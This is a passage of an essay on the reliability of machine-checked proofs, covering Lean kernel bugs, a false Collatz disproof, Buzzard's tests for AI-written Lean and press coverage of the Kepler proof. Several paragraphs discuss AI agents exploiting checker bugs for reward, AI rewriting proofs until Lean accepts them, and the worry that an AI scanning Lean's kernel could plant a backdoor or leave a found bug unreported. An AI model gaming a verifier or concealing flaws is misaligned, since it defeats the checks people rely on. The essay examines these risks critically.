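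Nanoda did not have this bug, but a different one let the same hidden expression through. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week before the Lean report, but the disproof had passed an older version of Nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda bug report.

An ordinary user would have been very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because it took metaprogramming, in which a user's code changes how Lean turns source text into a proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that such code can do almost anything while it runs, and calls this "terrifying" from a security standpoint. Hales and colleagues had set aside users who deliberately attack the system. That exception is harder to make when the user is an AI rewarded whenever the checker accepts its output. De Moura writes in *Machine-Checked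 Mathematics in the Age of AI*, "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

Lawrence Paulson, who originally developed Isabelle, blames the size of Lean's kernel. Lean builds complicated data types into the kernel, where a mistake can produce a contradiction. HOL Light and Isabelle avoid this risk by constructing those types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. Paulson recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and admits that Isabelle has had more bugs than either. He also doubts the value of independent checkers, because he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

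De Moura partly answers him in an account published two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone relied on, but they show that a second checker can help. A second checker helps less if it shares code with the first. A third checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because the relevant part was a port of the official kernel.

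There were other problems that summer. According to Lean (2026), a release on 22 July had already fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes how a fault in the code that cuts up strings of text, which is outside the kernel, made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct.

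In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) list regress among the fatal problems of automated proof, because whatever checks a proof needs checking itself. The July bug is a good example. But the flawed Collatz proof lasted three days, while mathematicians accepted Plemelj's flawed solution to Hilbert's 21st problem for 81 years. The comparison somewhat favors Lean, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts immediate attention and a false lemma in an obscure paper might not.

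### Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena blog, lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. His example is a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof of it.

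A Lean expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code. Other statements take far more reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main library. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. The statement of the Kepler conjecture is easier to check because it needs little more than distance, counting and pi.

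The code may also cover only part of the paper. OpenAI's paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, the algebra question open since 1960, comes with Lean code for one of its corollaries but not for its main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that the paper has Lean code could easily assume that the main theorem has been checked.

Comparator, a tool that checks Lean proofs, helps with part of this. Someone writes a challenge file with a gap where the proof should go, and the tool checks whether a submitted solution fills it. People can then read the statement separately from the proof, which may run to millions of lines. Comparator does not help if the challenge misstates the theorem, and Lean (2026) acknowledged that the Collatz bug could get past the tool.

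Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. Few mathematicians could repeat that check at home, whereas the main part of Flyspeck runs on a laptop. Buzzard writes that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody has yet worked through all four questions, though he has no reason to expect any of them to fail.

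### When the Lean proof departs from the written one

Bastounis and colleagues show how a wrong written proof can accompany a correct formal one. They gave ChatGPT a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with a proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorization equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof that used the correct roots. An AI working this way revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean cannot check whether the code follows the original argument.

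Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences when they compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code. One written lemma controls *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean version needs *m* + 5. Another estimate is stated and proved differently in Lean. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn the written argument or use the *m* + 4 lemma in other work, because the Lean proof does not support that version of the lemma.

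They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a result about the worst case and doesn't show that a typical paper is hard to translate. More usefully, they recommend that AI-written proofs in ordinary language go through the same peer review as any others.

### Hales on Lean's reliability

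On 9 October 2026, Hales published his essay about Lean as a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Hales starts his discussion of Lean's reliability with its logic, a form of type theory. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which leads to a contradiction whether or not it is a member of itself. Set theory avoids the paradox with axioms that don't allow such a set, and type theory makes it a syntax error to write one down. For mathematicians used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that gives "some reassurance". Werner showed how to translate set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms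 about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also lead to one in the extended set theory.

This reassurance is about the logic, but the Collatz bug was in the program. De Moura makes the same distinction when he calls it an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory.

Huxiu reports that Hales asks how anyone could prove that AI, which has already scanned Lean's kernel for bugs, left no hidden flaw or backdoor while scanning or repairing it. In Huxiu's account, he worries about whether mathematicians will still have solid grounds for trusting the whole chain of verification, though he does not deny the promise of AI-written formal proofs.

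The worry has some basis. An OpenAI researcher helped use an AI to search the kernel for bugs about two months before OpenAI released hundreds of papers with Lean code that depends on the kernel. De Moura's account does not suggest tampering, and the fixes are public. But inspecting them would not reveal a bug that an AI had found and failed to report. A proof that the kernel correctly implements Lean's logic would be a much better safeguard. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project is meant to provide one, but in August 2026 its proof of consistency did not yet cover inductive types, the part of Lean in which the Collatz bug occurred.

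## How journalists presented the debate

Few of these qualifications reached the general press, where the debate was mostly about whether to trust computers at all. One of the more detailed accounts is Natalie Wolchover's 2013 article in Quanta Magazine. She introduces a problem through other people and brings in Hales only in the second half, as the answer to it.

### The cast of the Quanta article

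Wolchover opens with Shalosh B. Ekhad, a computer credited as co-author of several mathematics papers. It belongs to Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University, who has listed it as a co-author since the late 1980s and accuses colleagues who prefer pencil and paper of "human-centric bigotry". He asked it to check a formula for the number of triangles with whole-number sides and a given perimeter, and it returned "True" after 37 calculations, in less than a second. In 2013 he expected that within 20 or 30 years computers would easily do most of what people do, a forecast that now looks too cautious for proving theorems. OpenAI has since named itself as the author of its 722 papers, a choice that Friedman in Proofs and Prompts calls highly unusual.

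Wolchover puts Zeilberger at one end of a spectrum of opinion. Constantin Teleman, who works without computers, represents the other end, though she doesn't explicitly place anyone there. She then turns to a meeting at Brown University in December 2012, where dozens of researchers discussed how to make computer results reliable. Jeremy Avigad, who was there, told her that mathematicians had no standards for checking a program. This leads to her main question of how far people looking for "ultimate truth" can trust computers.

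Jon Hanke, a number theorist, thought mathematicians already trusted computers too much. The best-selling mathematics programs, Mathematica, Maple and Magma, are closed source, so users cannot inspect the code. People have found bugs in all three. If Magma gives him the answer 3.765, Hanke said, he has no way of knowing that it is right. Sage, a free alternative with open code, was less powerful for most purposes, and academics had little reason to improve it. Hanke had written open-source software and used it to prove a theorem, but he got no credit for the software in a pre-tenure review. He left the University of Georgia for a job in finance.

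Wolchover brings in formal proof only after Hanke's complaint, as what some mathematicians see as the only way forward, and uses Hales as her example. This order suggests that formal proof would solve Hanke's problem, but in 2013 it could have solved only part of it, because formal calculation was so slow. A team could accept the slowness for one famous theorem, but it was impractical for somebody who used Magma every day. Wolchover mentions early on that Zeilberger writes his code in Maple, but she doesn't connect this with Hanke's complaint, even though the "True" in her opening scene is the kind of answer that Hanke says nobody can fully check.

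In the article, "trust" covers two worries. Hanke worries about whether the program calculated what it should have, and Teleman about whether a proof that gives people no insight is worth having. A program without bugs would satisfy Hanke but not Teleman. Formal proof deals with correctness, but the article ends on understanding, with Teleman calling a computer proof a kind of failure and even Zeilberger admitting that he enjoys following a proof from beginning to end. A reader could easily conclude that Hales had failed to answer an objection he wasn't trying to answer.

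Hales does not fit well anywhere on the spectrum. Zeilberger (2010), in *Opinion 112*, had already used the Kepler proof as a case of prejudice. He wrote that the *Annals* took years to accept it because its editors did not trust computers, but took only a couple of months to accept a human proof by Daniel Biss, in which Nikolai Mnev later found a serious flaw. The comparison is a fair criticism of refereeing, but distrust poorly explains the delay, since twelve referees spent years trying to check the proof. Zeilberger wanted mathematicians to trust computer-assisted proofs more than they did. Hales accepted that they should not have to take his code on trust, and set out to replace it with something a small kernel could check.

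Avigad told Wolchover that Flyspeck was "within a few months of completion", but it took another eighteen months. The largest calculation, the nonlinear inequalities, ran in July and August 2014, just before the announcement. The article doesn't mention that Flyspeck's credits list Avigad among its external advisers, so he may well have been passing on the team's own expectations. The project had already missed an earlier estimate, as Hales told Science in 2005 that it would take seven years, which would have ended in 2012. Quanta Magazine updated the article on 1 March 2013 to add background on the wider debate, and left Avigad's forecast in.

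### The Wired reprint

Wired reprinted the article that month under the headline "As Math Grows More Complex, Will Computers Reign?", which the blog post *From Wired* (2013) preserves. This nearly repeats the line that Quanta had printed under its own headline, but without the word "trust", and the question is now whether computers will take over.

A software developer answered the article's question in weird things' *no, computers can’t be trusted with math’s future* (2013). He suspected the question was click bait, and could not see why one problem should need 50,000 lines of code when an application of graph theory "shouldn't take more than a few functions". He had underestimated the problem, because listing the graphs was only one of the jobs the code did. His post never mentions formal proof, which the article presents as the remedy for the bugs he was worried about.

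Other short write-ups also focused on the first half of the article. Gizmodo used Zeilberger's work to argue that software was becoming a researcher as well as a tool. De Chant's *Computers making inroads in field of mathematics*, written for the broadcaster PBS, quoted a passage on mathematicians' reluctance to embrace computers and did not mention Hales. *From Wired* quoted Teleman's complaint about understanding.

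### How the news of August 2014 spread

Hales sent out his announcement, *Flyspeck project completion* (Hales 2014), on the afternoon of Sunday 10 August. In it, he claims that a formal proof gives "a much higher degree of certification" than peer review, but he doesn't suggest doing without referees. He also says that the new proof divides space differently from the old one, and that someone translated the classification of graphs by hand from one proof assistant to the other.

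New Scientist reported the story two days later. In *Proof confirmed of 400-year-old fruit-stacking problem*, Aron (2014) predicted a new era in which machines do the "grunt work" and people are free to think more deeply. Hales's remark that he suddenly felt ten years younger comes near the top of the report, and his remark about referees appears further down.

Most of the outlets that followed worked from New Scientist, and the remark about referees largely dropped out:

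- Gizmodo's *A Computer Has Finally Proven the Answer to a 400-Year-Old Math Problem* has only the "ten years younger" line.
- Physics Today's *Computer software verifies mathematical fruit-stacking proof* (2014) has neither quotation, and turns the announcement's claim about certification into something Hales "hopes" for.
- Phys.org's *Team announces construction of a formal computer-verified proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2014) does not quote Hales at all.
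- The Aperiodical's *The Flyspeck project is complete* doesn't quote him either, and jokes that a result that was already definitely true is now "definitely definitely true".

Two specialist blogs repeated the remark. M-Phi argued against it. *Formal proof completed for Kepler’s conjecture on sphere packing* replied "Perhaps", and warned that everything depended on the formalization being right. It also quoted Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh, who was less interested in referees than in the "sociological fact" that a world-famous mathematician had taken up automated theorem proving.

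General readers therefore mostly missed Hales's most provocative sentence, but Gizmodo made a broader claim of its own, that computers could now replace people in checking the hundreds of "ridiculously dense" proofs mathematicians write every year. Hales was talking about a proof that his team had spent more than a decade formalizing. Flyspeck took about 20 work-years, so formalizing 200 such proofs a year would have required 4,000 people working full-time.

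The reports also played down the code in the original proof. Gizmodo attributes the four years of refereeing to the proof's 300 pages and never mentions that the 1998 proof used a computer. Phys.org mentions the computer in brackets but also blames the length. Both therefore describe a long human proof that a computer finally confirmed, although a computer's calculations were the main thing that had worn the referees out. Wolchover had reported this correctly the year before.

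| Press claim | Primary papers and statements |
|---|---|
| Gizmodo: two programs had scrutinized the 300 pages | The programs checked the blueprint proof. Hales and colleagues write that the original "was not used for the formalization" |
| Phys.org: the announcement puts to rest any doubts about the 1998 proof | It does so for the theorem. Hales and colleagues do not vouch for the 1998 text or code |
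| Phys.org: the software "found no discrepancies" | The team corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in the program that listed the graphs |
| *Formal proof completed for Kepler’s conjecture on sphere packing*: Hales expected Flyspeck to take 20 years | He estimated 20 work-years, or two years for ten people |
| The Aperiodical: the project had been running since 1998 | Hales announced it in January 2003 |

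The errors about dates are harmless, but the confusion between the two proofs affects the argument about referees. Hales and his collaborators had found and repaired a gap in the 1998 text before the programs checked the proof, so the check did not confirm the referees' favourable verdict on that text.

The confusion is understandable, because the plan was once to have a computer check the original proof. In 2006 the University of Pittsburgh told reporters that Hales wanted to "prove the proof" by transcribing it into a form a computer could follow. He rebuilt the proof only after Marchal's discovery in 2007. The 2014 announcement describes the result as "the same general approach" with modifications, which a journalist in a hurry could take to mean the same proof. The team did not state plainly that it had not used the original until the 2015 paper.

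### From trusting computers to relying on them

Early reporters worried about computer errors. Within days of Hales's first announcement in August 1998, the Daily Telegraph's *How To Stack Oranges* (1998) warned that referees would have to check his programs line by line, and that the hardware might have had a glitch. It also pointed out that people make mistakes, citing Hsiang's flawed proof and the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Techdirt later put the worry about trust in its headline, *Do You Trust Computer Mathematicians?* (2004).

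In 2005 Dana Mackenzie wrote in Science that the computer, which seemed to be part of the problem, might also be the solution. His main example was Georges Gonthier of Microsoft, who had just verified the four-colour theorem with a proof assistant called Coq. The graph theorists Mackenzie contacted either had not heard of this work or were sceptical. Bojan Mohar of the University of Ljubljana had no serious doubts about the computer, but could not confirm that Gonthier had translated the human proof correctly. Others asked why they should trust Coq. Gonthier replied that about 100 people actively used it, that anyone could inspect its code, and that it ran on several kinds of computer. He added that readers of a printed proof also rely on a physical object, since they assume that the ink doesn't change when they turn back a page.

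That is a good answer to worries about hardware, but not to Mohar's doubt about the translation, which now also applies to AI-written Lean code. Mackenzie also distinguished correctness from understanding more clearly than Wolchover did eight years later. He wrote that proof assistants might take over certifying theorems and leave people to explain them, and he quoted the logician Harvey Friedman, who called certainty and explanation "two separate dimensions". He also wrote that a proof assistant could no more prove the four-colour theorem than an online thesaurus could write *Hamlet*. That is still true of the assistant alone, but AI systems now write proofs for it to check.

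The doubts had mostly gone from the publicity by the time the Flyspeck paper appeared in a journal in 2017. Cambridge University Press called it the "definitive resolution" of the problem in its release, *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture*. Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal, said cautiously that nobody had found "irreparable flaws" in the 1998 proof, but he also said that a program had checked the new one "with perfect rigor", which overlooks the hand translation between two programs. Quanta, whose 2013 headline ended in a question mark, later ran a caption above Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* saying that checkers such as Lean can give "ironclad assurances", which looks slightly too strong after the Collatz bug.

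The Economist's *AI models could offer mathematicians a common language* (April 2026) opens with Hales and reports that his fellow mathematicians needed "over a decade of checking and rechecking" before they were happy with his calculations. It doesn't mention Flyspeck, or that Hales himself led the checking. This is an odd omission from an article about AI and formal proof, since Flyspeck is the obvious precedent. The article also quotes Patrick Shafto of DARPA, the American defence research agency, who calls trust the "core bottleneck in mathematics". Reporters in 1998 had asked whether mathematicians could trust a computer's work, but in this article computers are supposed to speed up the checking of work that is largely mathematicians' own.

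Shafto went further in August in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026), an opinion piece in Time that called for mathematical verification to become a national mission. The clearest case of having no alternative to a computer check came in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and posted a four-page summary. The formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that a draft in ordinary language came to 250,000 pages and that Alpöge thought it unfit to post. The referees of the Kepler proof had at least started with 250 pages they could read, but anyone who wanted to check the Riemann proof that week had to rely on Lean.

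Journalists have moved from asking whether we can trust the machine towards asking whether we must rely on it, at least where correctness is concerned. The machine itself has also changed. In 1998 it was code that two people had written for one theorem, in 2014 it was a pair of proof assistants, and by 2026 it usually also included an AI that had found the proof. Yates, writing in Live Science, names the Kepler conjecture as a precedent and says that what has changed is how much AI systems can do reliably on their own. Hales thought relying on computers was necessary well before the press did, since Wolchover had already reported his view that they "must become the judge" of proofs too long for people.

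The argument about understanding has changed little. When Flyspeck was new, the mathematician Pierre Deligne said that he believes a proof if he understands it, and Teleman said much the same ten years later. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede now propose making this part of the definition, so that only something people can share, follow and learn from counts as a proof. That might settle whether to call 17 million lines of Lean a proof, but not whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It would also make it harder to count the 1998 Kepler proof as one, because it gives a reader little insight into why each of its thousands of graphs fails.
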